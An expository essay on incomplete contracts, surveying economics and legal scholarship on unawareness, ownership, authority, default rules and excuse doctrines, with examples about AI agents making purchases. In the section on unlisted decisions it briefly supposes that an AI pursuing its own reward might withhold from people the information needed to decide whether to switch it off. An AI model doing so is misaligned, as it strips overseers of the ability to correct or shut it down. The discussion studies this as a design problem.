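Tirole's buyer has to search for the flaw, but often one party is better informed from the start. Filiz-Ozbay considers an insurer who knows every kind of damage that can occur and a customer who has thought of only some. The insurer can make the customer aware of the others by mentioning them in the contract.

In one of her examples, a good is worth 1,000 and will suffer damage of 100 with 99% probability, or 900 with 1%. The customer has thought only of the smaller damage. The insurer can stay silent about the larger one and charge 100 for cover against the smaller, for an average profit of 1. If the insurer mentions the larger damage, the customer has to guess its probability. A customer who decides that the larger damage is 99% likely will pay up to 895.96 for full cover. The insurer's average payout is 108, so its profit can average almost 788.

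The customer should find this offer strange. If damage of 900 really were 99% likely, the insurer would make less than 4 on average by covering it, but 99 by never mentioning it. Filiz-Ozbay therefore also requires that the contract seem to the customer to be the insurer's best choice. A contract that keeps the customer unaware can always pass this test, because it tells the customer nothing new that would raise suspicion. In some cases no contract that mentions everything can pass. A clause that excludes everything not listed does not protect the customer either, because it appears to exclude nothing if the contract covers everything the customer has thought of.

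Competition between insurers can help reveal risks the customer has not foreseen. If several insurers know all the risks, there is an equilibrium in which they all cover every risk at cost. Other equilibria still leave the customer unaware of some risks. But if an unmentioned damage is at least as bad for the customer as the average of those already foreseen, the insurers cannot all stay silent about it in a symmetric equilibrium, because one of them could win the customer by mentioning it.

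An employer may have a reason to disclose a risk even without competitors. In *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, Auster (2012) considers a firm owner who hires a manager. One of the firm's products may harm consumers and force a recall, a possibility the manager has never thought of. The owner can say nothing and pay the manager as little as possible if a recall happens. If the manager's average pay is 100 and the chance of a recall is 1%, silence saves about 1. But if the manager's effort makes a recall much less likely, a recall is evidence of poor effort, and the owner can use it to motivate the manager only if the manager knows about the risk. If this makes it 5 cheaper to motivate the manager, the owner should mention the risk. If the chance of a recall were 30%, silence would save 30 and the owner would say nothing. Owners therefore reveal events that are unlikely but are strong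 evidence about effort. If they could observe effort directly, they would reveal nothing.

In these models, the party who writes the contract knows more. Employers also know more in *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012), but there the workers are unaware of some of their own possible actions. Employers use the contract to make workers aware of these actions if few are unaware, and leave them unaware if many are.

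Francetich and Schipper (2025) reverse the roles in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*. A client, such as a homeowner remodeling a house, hires a contractor who understands the job better. The client hasn't thought of everything that affects the cost, and the contractor can explain what is missing before the client makes an offer.

If the client has overlooked only reasons why the job might be expensive, contractors with high costs will always mention those reasons, since otherwise they would get no acceptable offer. When there are three possible cost levels and the client is unaware of the highest, the cheaper contractors speak up too. The client has to pay them enough that they don't pretend to have higher costs, and has to pay them more once there is a higher cost they could claim. With more cost levels, some cheaper contractors may prefer to stay silent, because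 the client may concentrate on the expensive contractors and offer no contract that suits these cheaper ones.

If the client has overlooked only reasons why the job might be cheap, no contractor mentions them. Mentioning them would make all the contractors look overpriced, and those with low costs do well from the offer an uninformed client makes. The client remains unaware and cannot tell from the contractors' silence that it has overlooked anything.

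### Rewarding people who speak up

Pram and Schipper designed a mechanism that pays people to share what they have thought of. Its designer cannot specify in advance what to do in situations nobody has described yet, but can promise to carry out whatever is best given everything the participants have raised by the end. A court could check afterwards whether the designer kept this promise.

Suppose three builders bid to dig a foundation near a railway station, and only builder 2 has thought of unexploded bombs:

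| | First bid | Bid after hearing about bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Builder 1 | 100 | 130 |
| Builder 2 | 112 | 112 |
| Builder 3 | 110 | 125 |

In an ordinary auction where the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, builder 1 would win at 110 and then discover that the work costs 130. In Pram and Schipper's version, a mediator shares builder 2's warning with everyone and lets them revise their bids, repeating this until nobody has anything to add. Builder 2 then wins at 125, and the work costs 112 instead of 130. The buyer also pays a reward to a builder who alone was first to raise the most complete set of considerations. Without this reward, builders might hide a problem that would raise their own costs.

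Pram and Schipper proved that people in such mechanisms do best by reporting honestly and sharing everything they are aware of. They also showed that the parties can reach an efficient outcome without running a deficit, even when events are unforeseen. In their more general mechanism, however, participants may have to help pay for the reward when someone else raises a new consideration. People who suspect they are missing something may refuse to join because they fear paying for ideas they cannot yet imagine.

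In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2023) studies a client who depends on a single expert. In each round, the expert reveals something new and the client proposes a contract, which the expert can accept or reject. The process ends when the expert rejects a proposal or has nothing new to reveal. A client who wants the best guaranteed result, whatever the expert may know, should propose in each round the contract that would be best if the expert had nothing more to reveal.

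These procedures reveal only what at least one participant already knows. If neither the plant nor the mine has thought of ash, no reward will make either mention it before they sign. They can still agree on who will decide what to do when a problem they didn't foresee turns up.

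## Who decides when the contract is silent?

When the plant and the mine discover that ash matters, somebody has to choose which coal to deliver, because their contract does not specify it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished the specific rights that a contract lists from *residual control rights*, the rights to decide whatever it leaves open. A firm that wants many specific rights over another firm's assets may do better to buy all the rights that the contract does not mention than to list each one it wants.

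Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract does not mention a second run, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define ownership of an asset as the right to control every aspect of its use that the owner has not signed away or lost to the government. Ownership is separate from how people are paid. An insurance company can pay employees and independent agents the same commission, but only the independent agents own their client lists.

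### How ownership protects an investment

In the original hold-up example, the seller could spend 6 to make a product worth 10 more to the buyer, but would get only 5 of the 10 by bargaining. Now suppose the work requires a special machine, and a seller who owns it could earn 4 by selling the adapted product to someone else. If the buyer owns the machine, the seller can't sell elsewhere and still gets 5. If the seller owns it, the seller gets 4 even if bargaining fails. A deal with the buyer adds another 6, which they split equally, so the seller gets 4 + 3 = 7. This exceeds the cost of 6, so the seller invests.

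In general, if an investment adds *g* to the gains from trade and the investor could get *a* of this without the other side, the investor receives

*a* + ½(*g* − *a*) = ½(*g* + *a*).

If *g* = 10 and the investment costs 6, the seller will invest only if *a* is more than 2. The fallback also has to depend on the investment. A seller who could earn 4 from the machine without adapting the product would gain only 3 by adapting it, and so would not spend the 6.

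Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to many people and many assets. They defined ownership solely as the right to exclude others from using an asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper's and the customer's agreement. The three split the 240 equally, so the chef gets 80, which is less than the cost of learning the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and bargain with the customer alone. The chef then gets 120, which more than covers the cost.

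The chef would also get 120 by owning the yacht. But suppose the skipper can also spend 100 learning the history of the local islands, which is worth another 240 to the customer. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would get only 80 and would not invest. Both will invest only if the customer owns the yacht. It can therefore be best to give an asset to someone who invests nothing, if that person is indispensable.

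### What the other side loses

The buyer may have something to invest too. Suppose the buyer can spend 3 on training staff, which adds 5 to the gains from trade, and that a buyer who owns the machine could get 2 of the 5 without the seller. The same formula gives each side's return:

| | Seller owns the machine | Buyer owns the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's return on spending 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Buyer's return on spending 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
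| Who invests | Seller | Buyer |
| Joint gain after costs | 4 | 2 |

The side whose investment is more valuable should own the machine, and here that is the seller. Neither seller nor buyer ownership achieves the full gain of 6, because giving control to one side takes it from the other. If the plant buys the mine, for example, it no longer has to fear high-ash coal. But the mine's manager now needs permission to try a new idea, and the plant can demand part of the gain in return.

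Grossman and Hart argue that if the plant buys the mine, it cannot make a binding promise to the manager to intervene only when this helps them both. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance, so nobody can write down when the owner may use them. If the promise could be made binding, the plant could also pay the manager all of the mine's profit. The merged firm could then copy whatever the separate firms did and sometimes do better, so there would be no limit to how large a firm should grow.

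Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the same reasoning to prisons. American governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and much else, but leave gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can use its control to save money by hiring unqualified guards, much as the mine can by digging high-ash coal. It also has more reason than a public warden to look for harmless savings and better rehabilitation programmes. The three economists considered the case for private maximum-security prisons weak and cited some evidence that private prisons are more violent. They thought private companies might do better at running halfway houses, where violence is less of a problem.

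The theory concerns control over things, not people. If only the present manager can run the mine, the plant gains little by buying it, because the manager can demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal. Holmström (1999) objected in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do.

### Control that shifts with events

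Control does not have to stay with one side. Hart describes a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which a manager with no money needs an investor. Running the business gives the manager private benefits, such as pursuing a vision for the company, that nobody can transfer to the investor. Suppose a mine needs 75 from an investor, who will receive all the profit, and that good and bad times are equally likely:

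| | Profit from carrying on | Manager's private benefit from carrying on | Profit from selling the mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 90 | 30 | 100 |
| Bad times | 20 | 30 | 70 |

An investor who is always in control will always sell. In good times, selling adds 10 in profit but destroys a benefit of 30, and the manager has no money to pay the investor not to sell. A manager who is always in control will carry on in bad times unless the investor pays at least 30 for a sale. The investor then keeps at most 40 in bad times and averages at most 65, too little to justify investing 75. If the manager has control in good times and the investor in bad times, the investor averages 80 and each makes the better choice when in control.

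Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found terms of this kind in venture capital contracts. An investor might gain control of the board if the start-up's earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and give up most control rights if the company did very well. These triggers suit unforeseen contingencies because the contract has to name the fall in earnings but not its cause.

An ordinary loan also shifts control, but the trigger is a missed payment. Hart gives the example of a manager who owes 80 and has only 40. The lender can sell the assets for 60, although they would earn 100 next year if left in place. The manager would promise part of the 100 in return for more time. But the assets will be worthless after next year, so the lender would then have no way to make the manager pay. The lender therefore sells the assets now.

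### When the person in charge knows less

The right to decide is of little use to someone who does not know what to choose. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call this right *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In their model, an agent looks for a project and recommends one to a principal, who may also investigate. If the principal learns which project is best, she chooses it. If she learns nothing, she approves the agent's proposal because picking blindly could be much worse, so the agent has real authority.

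Let *E* be the chance that the principal finds out which project is best and *e* the chance that the agent does. The principal's best project is worth *B* to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Before the cost of investigating, the principal expects

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*.

A better-informed principal loses less to the agent's bias, but also gives the agent less reason to search. Suppose *B* is 100 and α is 0.9. The agent gains 9 from getting its favourite project, and searching hard enough to have a chance *e* of finding it lowers the agent's payoff by 5 × *e*². If the principal never investigates, the agent chooses *e* = 0.9 and the principal's expected payoff is 81. If the principal has a 20% chance of finding the best project and overruling the agent, the agent cuts *e* to 0.72 and the principal's expected payoff falls to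 about 72, even if investigating takes no effort. If their interests are further apart, with α at 0.4, the same information raises the principal's expected payoff from 36 to about 43.

A principal can encourage the agent to search by giving up formal authority, but can then no longer overrule a bad choice. Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should tend to delegate decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to themselves. They should keep decisions on subjects they already know well, where the agent's search adds little. A compromise is to let the agent act without approval but allow the principal to stop a project at some cost. If stopping it costs 20, the principal will intervene to gain 50 but not to gain 10.

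Formal authority can also keep the principal from getting information. An agent that may be overruled will help the principal investigate only if it expects to do better under the principal's choice than by trying to get its own way. If their interests are far apart, the agent keeps quiet. An agent with the final say can still insist on its own favourite, so it always benefits from a better-informed principal as long as sharing the information takes no effort or resources.

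### Why own anything if a contract could do better?

Ownership protects the seller in these examples by improving its position in later bargaining. Hart raised the objection that a contract could do this directly. The plant and the mine could agree that whenever something is missing from their contract, the plant will make an offer and the mine may only accept or refuse. The plant would then get the whole gain and could safely build next to the mine without buying it.

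This gives the mine's manager no reason to cut costs, because the plant would lower its offer by the full saving. Owning the mine would help, since the manager could threaten to sell the coal elsewhere. Suppose this fallback is worth 10 minus half the cost of production. Lowering the cost from 6 to 4 then raises the fallback from 7 to 8. But a payment of 10 plus half the cost would have the same effect. The manager would receive 13 at a cost of 6, or 12 at a cost of 4, and so keep 7 or 8 after costs. A court cannot verify the cost, but Maskin and Tirole's procedure of announcements and challenges could reveal it, so the manager would not need to own the mine to have a reason to cut costs.

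Hart and Moore's 1999 reply restored the role of ownership, but Hart was uncomfortable with its strong assumptions, among them that the parties cannot involve outsiders. He also said he knew of no one who had used Maskin and Tirole's mechanisms in the eighteen years since their publication. Some economists attributed this to judges not understanding or enforcing such contracts. Hart answered that many judges are smart and would eventually have learned to enforce these contracts if the contracts solved the problem. He concluded that the parties are not fully rational.

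### Contracts as reference points

Hart and Moore (2008) built a theory on this conclusion in *Contracts as Reference Points*. They distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which it cannot. A judge can tell whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not whether the cake was good. People who feel badly treated keep to the letter but withhold performance within the spirit, which Hart and Moore call *shading*. They assume that a contract negotiated under competition sets what people feel entitled to. Each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows, but nothing better.

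Hart's lecture gives an example in which a good is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller either 10 or 16. A court cannot verify the cost, and either side may refuse to trade. A flexible contract lets the buyer pick any price from 10 to 16, so they can always trade. But when the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10 and the seller, who had hoped for 16, feels short-changed by 6. If sellers shade by half of what they feel they have lost, the buyer loses 3. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10, which avoids resentment but prevents trade when the cost is 16. If the chance of the high cost is 20%, the buyer expects:

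- flexible contract: 0.8 × (10 − 3) + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4
- rigid contract: 0.8 × 10 = 8

The flexible contract becomes better once the chance of the high cost exceeds 3 in 7.

A mechanism of announcements and challenges doesn't solve this problem, because it also leaves open several outcomes that people can resent. The theory also suggests why employers fix the wage in advance and choose the tasks later. Both sides care intensely about the price, so leaving it open causes more bad feeling than leaving the task open. The arrangement resembles employment if the buyer chooses the task and independent contracting if the seller does.

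Under the same title, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) reported a laboratory test. Each buyer chose between a rigid and a flexible contract, and two sellers then competed for it in an auction. The auction set the fixed price in a rigid contract and the lowest possible price in a flexible one. The seller's cost was low 80% of the time, and only a flexible contract allowed trade when it was high. Sellers could deliver poor quality, which cost them 5 and the buyer 40, so a selfish seller would never do it. If everyone were selfish, buyers would always choose the flexible contract and earn 93 on average, compared with 86 from a rigid one. The results were different:

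| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers shaded more under the contract that paid them more. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes does not easily explain this, since the rigid contract divided the gains less equally. Lowering the highest price in the flexible contract from 140 to 95 left the buyer no choice of price in the high-cost case. Sellers then provided normal quality 95% of the time in that case, up from 70%, although they received slightly less. When a random draw replaced the auction, normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%, which suggests that competition had made the low price seem fair.

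Buyers still chose the flexible contract half the time, often to avoid the risk of no trade. Fehr and colleagues note that the flexible contract would have been more profitable with different parameters, such as a higher chance of high costs. The experiment supports the idea that a contract shapes what people resent, but it did not test who should own an asset.

In the experiment, the contract left the price to the buyer. In more recent work, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart let the parties renegotiate and assume that each feels entitled to more than half of the gain. If renegotiation brings a gain of 10 and each feels entitled to 6 but gets 5, both feel short-changed by 1 and shade a little. Leaving a decision to later bargaining therefore causes some loss even when the parties reach the best outcome.

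### Unlisted decisions in an AI agent's commitments

Suppose an AI agent has committed a restaurant to buying 100 pounds of peas, and a hurricane leaves the farmer with only frozen ones. The contract does not mention frozen peas. The agent, the restaurant, the farmer or an outside arbiter could have the right to decide whether frozen peas are acceptable.

Leaving the decision to the agent makes use of what it knows and gives it a reason to find out more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to selling a firm to the person who runs it. A human owner decides well because they bear the results. To get the same effect with an AI, designers would have to reward it for the results of the whole activity. For example, the reward for a system that tags photographs on a social network might depend on the network's size and advertising revenue as well as on the tags. An agent that has the power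 to decide but is rewarded only for completing purchases might accept frozen peas that the restaurant cannot use.

Letting the restaurant decide protects it against mistakes in the agent's reward. But an owner who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day will approve most of them unread, and real authority will pass to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also conclude from Aghion and Tirole that an AI's behaviour may depend on what it believes a human knows, as well as on how often humans intervene. An AI that pursues its own reward may have reason to withhold the information a person would need to decide whether to switch it off. Designers therefore have to weigh the information that human oversight requires against its effect on the agent's work.

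Giving the farmer the right to decide would protect an investment made for this one customer, such as planting a variety of pea that nobody else buys, because the restaurant could no longer invent objections to force down the price. But the farmer could act like the mine with its high-ash coal and deliver whatever is cheapest. A fixed price and a short list of acceptable substitutes would limit the farmer's ability to do that.

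The right to decide can also shift with events, as it does in venture capital. The agent might decide when $50 or less is at stake, and the restaurant when the stakes are higher. This rule works even for a hurricane that nobody foresaw, as long as someone can estimate the loss. It protects the restaurant from the agent's worst mistakes, but it doesn't protect the farmer, who still depends on the other side's decision.

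A neutral arbiter protects each side from the other. One reason Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give for leaving a contract incomplete is that someone who decides later may have better information than the parties had when they signed. But the arbiter can use only verifiable facts, and needs a rule for deciding what the parties owe each other when their contract does not provide one.

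## What rules fill the gaps?

Courts already fill gaps in contracts with *default rules*, which are terms that apply when the parties have not agreed otherwise. If a restaurant orders 100 pounds of peas and the contract leaves out the price, an American court will usually supply a reasonable one. The parties can replace a default by writing a different term, which they could not do with a mandatory rule such as a minimum wage.

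### Terms that most people would choose

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner compared ways to choose a default. A *majoritarian* default supplies the term that most parties would have chosen. Suppose 100 pairs of buyers and sellers sign similar contracts, where 80 pairs want term A, 20 want term B, and it costs a pair 3 to write its own term. If A is the default, 20 pairs opt out at a total cost of 60, compared with 80 pairs at a total cost of 240 if B is the default.

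The term most parties want is not always the cheapest default, because opting out costs some parties more than others. Suppose the 80 pairs are companies whose lawyers can replace a term for 1, while each of the other 20 pairs includes a private customer who would have to spend 10 to learn about the rule and change it. Opting out would then cost a total of 200 under default A but only 80 under default B.

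A court could instead ask what the two parties in front of it would have wanted. The answer might suit them better, but the court would have to learn a lot about their business, and they would find its decision harder to predict. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, point out that over several centuries common-law courts developed only a small set of defaults for commercial contracts. People in very different trades have to be willing to accept the same rule, so it cannot depend much on context. One such rule sets damages at the difference between the market price and the contract price, so the court needs to know only those two prices. If the farmer fails to deliver peas promised for $200, and peas now cost $260 elsewhere, the farmer owes $60.

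For some gaps, no term is best for the two parties together. For example, any price between $700 and $1,000 for Shavell's custom desk gives the maker and the buyer the same joint gain. *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) explores filling such a gap with a term that favours the stronger party, since the two would probably have agreed on something similar.

### Terms that make people speak up

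Ayres and Gertner argued that a court should sometimes fill a gap with a term that one or both parties dislike. This *penalty default* gives them a reason to write their own term and reveal information by doing so. For instance, American courts will supply a missing price, but they generally won't enforce a sale if the contract leaves out the quantity. In effect, this sets the quantity at zero, which hardly anyone who signs a contract wants. The rule makes the parties state a quantity, which they can do much more easily than a court can work one out later.

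The best-known example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). The crankshaft of a flour mill broke, and the owners hired carriers to take it to an engineering firm as a pattern for a new one. The carriers delivered it late, so the mill stood idle for several extra days. The court held that the carriers did not owe the lost profits, because they had no reason to expect that a late shaft would stop the mill. To recover an unusual loss, a customer has to tell the carrier about the risk beforehand.

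Suppose 90 of a carrier's 100 customers would each lose 10 from a delay and the other 10 would each lose 200. The chance of a delay is 10%, and the carrier can lower it to 2% by spending 5 per customer on special care. This care saves an ordinary customer 0.80 on average and a high-stakes customer 16, so only the high-stakes customers should get it.

If the carrier has to pay for every loss but can't tell customers apart, it has to base its decisions on the average loss of 29. Special care would save it 2.32 per shipment, which is less than the care costs, so no customer gets it. The carrier charges everyone 2.90 to cover the risk. High-stakes customers don't reveal their stakes, because the carrier would charge them more.

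Under the rule in *Hadley*, the carrier owes a silent customer only the ordinary loss of 10. A high-stakes customer who says nothing pays 1 to cover this risk and bears the remaining loss of 190, which comes to 19 on average, for an expected total of 20. One who speaks up pays 9, which covers 5 for special care and 4 for the remaining risk, and so saves 11.

This calculation assumes that carriers compete. A customer who speaks up also reveals a willingness to pay up to 20, and a carrier without competitors might charge nearly that much. The legal scholar Jason Johnston made this objection in 1990. *Hadley* also may not be a penalty default at all, since the rule suits the 90 ordinary customers. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) reports that major scholars have disagreed ever since about which rules qualify, if any do.

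A penalty default, like Pram and Schipper's rewards for speaking up, can only get people to disclose what they already know. It could not have made the power plant or the mine mention ash, though it might have made them think harder before they signed.

### When a surprise excuses a promise

Courts generally hold people to their promises even if performance costs more than they expected. English and American courts once made an exception only when performance had become impossible, for example because a hired concert hall had burned down. *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* cites a 1987 ruling in which an American court said that the growth of commerce in the nineteenth century made such a strict rule unworkable.

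Under the modern doctrine of *impracticability*, a court may excuse a party if an unexpected event has made performance extremely burdensome. *Frustration of purpose* applies when performance is still possible but no longer serves its purpose. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man had rented rooms overlooking the route of Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, the procession did not take place, and the court excused the man from paying. Many countries outside the common-law tradition have a doctrine of *hardship*, which often begins with a request to renegotiate. If the talks fail, a court may end the contract or, under some versions, change its terms.

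American sales law excuses a seller if an event has made delivery impracticable and both sides had assumed that no such event would happen. According to an official comment on this rule, a rise in cost is not enough by itself, since people agree on fixed prices to cover that risk, but a severe shortage caused by war, an embargo or a local crop failure may be enough. The farmer who lost the peas in a hurricane therefore has a good argument, especially if the contract called for peas from that farm. The argument is much weaker if the farmer could have bought peas elsewhere for a little more.

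Judges apply these doctrines sparingly. *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, by Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite, discusses a ship that the American government chartered from the Transatlantic Financing Corporation to carry wheat to Iran. Six days after it sailed, Egypt closed the Suez Canal, and the ship had to go around the Cape of Good Hope. The detour added about $44,000 to the cost of a voyage priced at about $306,000. Transatlantic delivered the wheat and sued for the difference, but lost in 1966. The court ruled that a company could not carry out the contract, collect the agreed price and also claim its extra costs. When the canal closed again in 1967, another ship operator sued over extra costs of nearly a third of the agreed price, and also lost.

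Courts disagree about how surprising an event has to be before it releases someone from a contract. In 1974, a Massachusetts court asked whether the parties could reasonably have foreseen the event as a real possibility. If so, they had tacitly left the risk with whoever made the promise. Other courts have asked only whether the parties did foresee it. In one case, a family sold its business to a cancer institute in a deal that depended on favourable tax treatment, which the tax authority then refused. The family got the business back, although an adverse ruling was in some sense foreseeable. The stricter test gives people more reason to think ahead, while the lenient one protects them when they haven't.

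### Allocating risks that nobody has named

In *Contractual Allocations of Unknown Risks* (1992), the legal scholar George Triantis rejected one justification for these doctrines, that courts must allocate the risks parties have not thought of because the parties cannot do it themselves. He argued that parties can allocate an unknown risk as part of a broader category they do know. For example, they can agree on who will pay if a voyage costs more than expected without foreseeing that a canal will close. A fixed price leaves that risk with the carrier, whatever the cause.

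The carrier can also charge for the risk of unexpected costs. If 1 voyage in 20 costs 100 more than planned, for reasons the carrier can't list, it can add 5 to the price of each voyage. If a court later excuses the carrier, the customer bears a risk it has already paid the carrier to take. The parties can instead agree that either may cancel when the cost rises by more than half.

This resembles Maskin and Tirole's argument that parties who can forecast their payoffs don't need to describe events. In both cases, the contract covers an event's consequences and leaves out its cause. But Maskin and Tirole's parties need to know every set of payoffs that might occur, and they use a mechanism to reveal which one did. The resulting contract selects the best action each time. Triantis's parties need only a rough idea of how often costs rise and by how much. They can use an ordinary clause that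 settles who bears the loss, though it may not lead to the best action.

Both approaches depend on forecasts. If the parties have never thought of anything as costly as ash, they will set too low a price for "any rise in costs". It is also unclear exactly which events a broad category covers. A *force majeure* clause typically excuses delays due to war, natural disaster or any other cause beyond a party's control. Anderlini and colleagues point out that half an inch of snow is beyond anyone's control and may slow a delivery truck slightly, yet no court would excuse the delay. Someone still has to decide how serious an event must be to excuse a delay.

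### Insurance against surprises

Anderlini and colleagues built a model to find where a court should set that threshold. They call the model's events unforeseen, but in Tirole's terms these are only indescribable, because the parties know that something may go wrong.

In the model, a seller who dislikes risk agrees to make a good for a buyer who is indifferent to risk. A surprise can raise the seller's cost and the good's value to the buyer by the same amount, so the two should trade whether or not it happens. If the court enforces a fixed price, the seller bears the whole increase in cost. If the court voids the contract, the seller can negotiate a new price that covers the increase. A court that voids contracts after surprises therefore insures the seller against them.

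The cost of this insurance is that buyers invest less. A buyer can spend money in advance to make the good more valuable, for instance by training staff to use it. The model gives the seller all the bargaining power once the court has voided the contract, so the buyer then loses the entire return on the investment. Let *h* be the probability that the court enforces the contract. If an investment of *e* adds *e* × *R* to the good's value and costs *w*(*e*), the buyer invests up to the point where

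*w*′(*e*) = *h* × *R*.

Suppose *R* is 10 and the cost is 10 × *e*²:

| Share of contracts the court voids | Buyer's investment *e* | Joint gain from the investment, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the court can void 1 contract in 10 with almost no loss, but voiding half of them destroys a quarter of the gain.

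The buyer's investment depends only on how often the court voids contracts, while insurance is most valuable against the largest risks. A court that voids 10% of contracts should therefore void the 10% with the largest risks. Anderlini and colleagues proved that the best rule is always to enforce the contract if the risk is below some threshold and void it if the risk is above. The court should void some contracts, because the possible loss in the model has no upper limit, but not those with very small risks.

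The court in this model knows roughly how much a surprise could cost, but it can't measure the actual cost. If it could, the parties would agree on a price that adjusts to the cost and would not need the court's protection. Transatlantic's extra costs, for example, included whatever the ship could have earned elsewhere during the longer voyage, which is hard for a judge to establish.

Surprise alone should not excuse someone from a contract, because almost every event has some feature nobody foresaw. The model gives courts a reason to consider the size of the risk too. A partner who wants to back out then gains little by pointing to a minor surprise. However, the model does not cover partners who cause a surprise themselves.

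By the time a case reaches court, the investment is sunk, and excusing one party only transfers money from the other. The benefit goes to later parties, who learn from the decision what to expect. A judge who excuses a carrier after the closure of the Suez Canal must therefore consider whether the ruling will also cover other canals, or any event that makes shipping more expensive. A broad ruling insures more people but makes more of them reluctant to invest. In *Krell*, neither side seems to have invested much, so Anderlini and colleagues see little efficiency reason for or against excusing the man who rented the rooms. They think the court was concerned with fairness.

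The best threshold depends on the parties. Those who rely on large investments need a stricter court than those who mainly want insurance. Anderlini and colleagues suggest this may be one reason businesses choose the law of a particular state, such as New York or Delaware, to govern their contracts.

### Terms that an AI's reward leaves out

People rarely need a court to tell them what an incomplete contract requires. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. When someone later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks the vase over because breaking it doesn't affect the reward.

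A human mover who earns a fixed amount per box would walk around the vase, although the contract does not mention vases either. The mover would expect to pay for a broken vase, and might also lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Law and culture thus add implied terms to the contract, and both sides can predict roughly what those terms are. These terms also protect the mover, since an employer who locks the door cannot reasonably complain that the boxes are still outside.

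The designers could penalize the robot for breaking vases or for changing anything else in the room. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving an AI a full list of human values is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, the robot should perhaps let the vase break, but perhaps not if the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely.

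They conjecture that an AI will need to predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation, and to count that condemnation against them. People learn to do this early. Children between two and three already understand that a rule can apply in one context but not another. Learning a community's rules differs from learning one person's preferences because the rules emerge from how a whole group behaves.

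Language models have learned much about such rules from human writing, which gives them an advantage over the robot with the boxes. To fill gaps in contracts, they also have to apply the rules consistently. In a 2024 case about whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", the American judge Kevin Newsom suggested that courts might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words. Tests published the following year were discouraging. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (Choi, 2025) found that the models' judgements depended heavily on the phrasing of the question and on how developers had trained the model. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that the models' answers agreed only weakly to moderately with those of human readers.

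These researchers tested models older than today's best, so their results may overstate the problem. But a default rule helps people only if they can predict it. If the restaurant's agent decides that "peas" includes frozen peas when the question is worded one way but not another, the farmer can't rely on either answer.

### When an agent does something unexpected

Lawmakers have begun to write default rules for agents that make or carry out contracts. Countries can adopt the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, as their own law. Under it, a court may not reject a contract merely because no human reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an action by an automated system counts as an act of the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the outcome was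 unexpected.

Article 8 adds an exception, which UNCITRAL left optional for each country. The other party may not rely on the system's action if two conditions hold:

- The person using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

If a small restaurant's agent orders 100,000 pounds of peas instead of 100, a farmer who has supplied the restaurant for years should realize that something has gone wrong, and so can't hold the restaurant to the order. But if the agent accepts frozen peas after the hurricane, and the farmer has no way of knowing that the restaurant can't use them, the restaurant has to take them, however surprised it is. As in *Hadley*, the result depends on what the other side could have known, so the restaurant can protect itself by telling the farmer beforehand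 that it needs fresh peas. This kind of rule also matters in disputes such as *Quoine v B2C2*, in which trading software made deals at absurd prices.

Article 8 deals with surprising actions by a machine. Surprising events in the world still fall under the excuse doctrines of ordinary contract law, which determine whether the hurricane excuses the farmer. The parties can agree not to apply Article 8. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth text is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's more recent model laws, including the one that contains Article 8.

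AI companies also decide how their models should fill gaps. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It removed much of its detailed guidance on style and organized the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within limits OpenAI sets.

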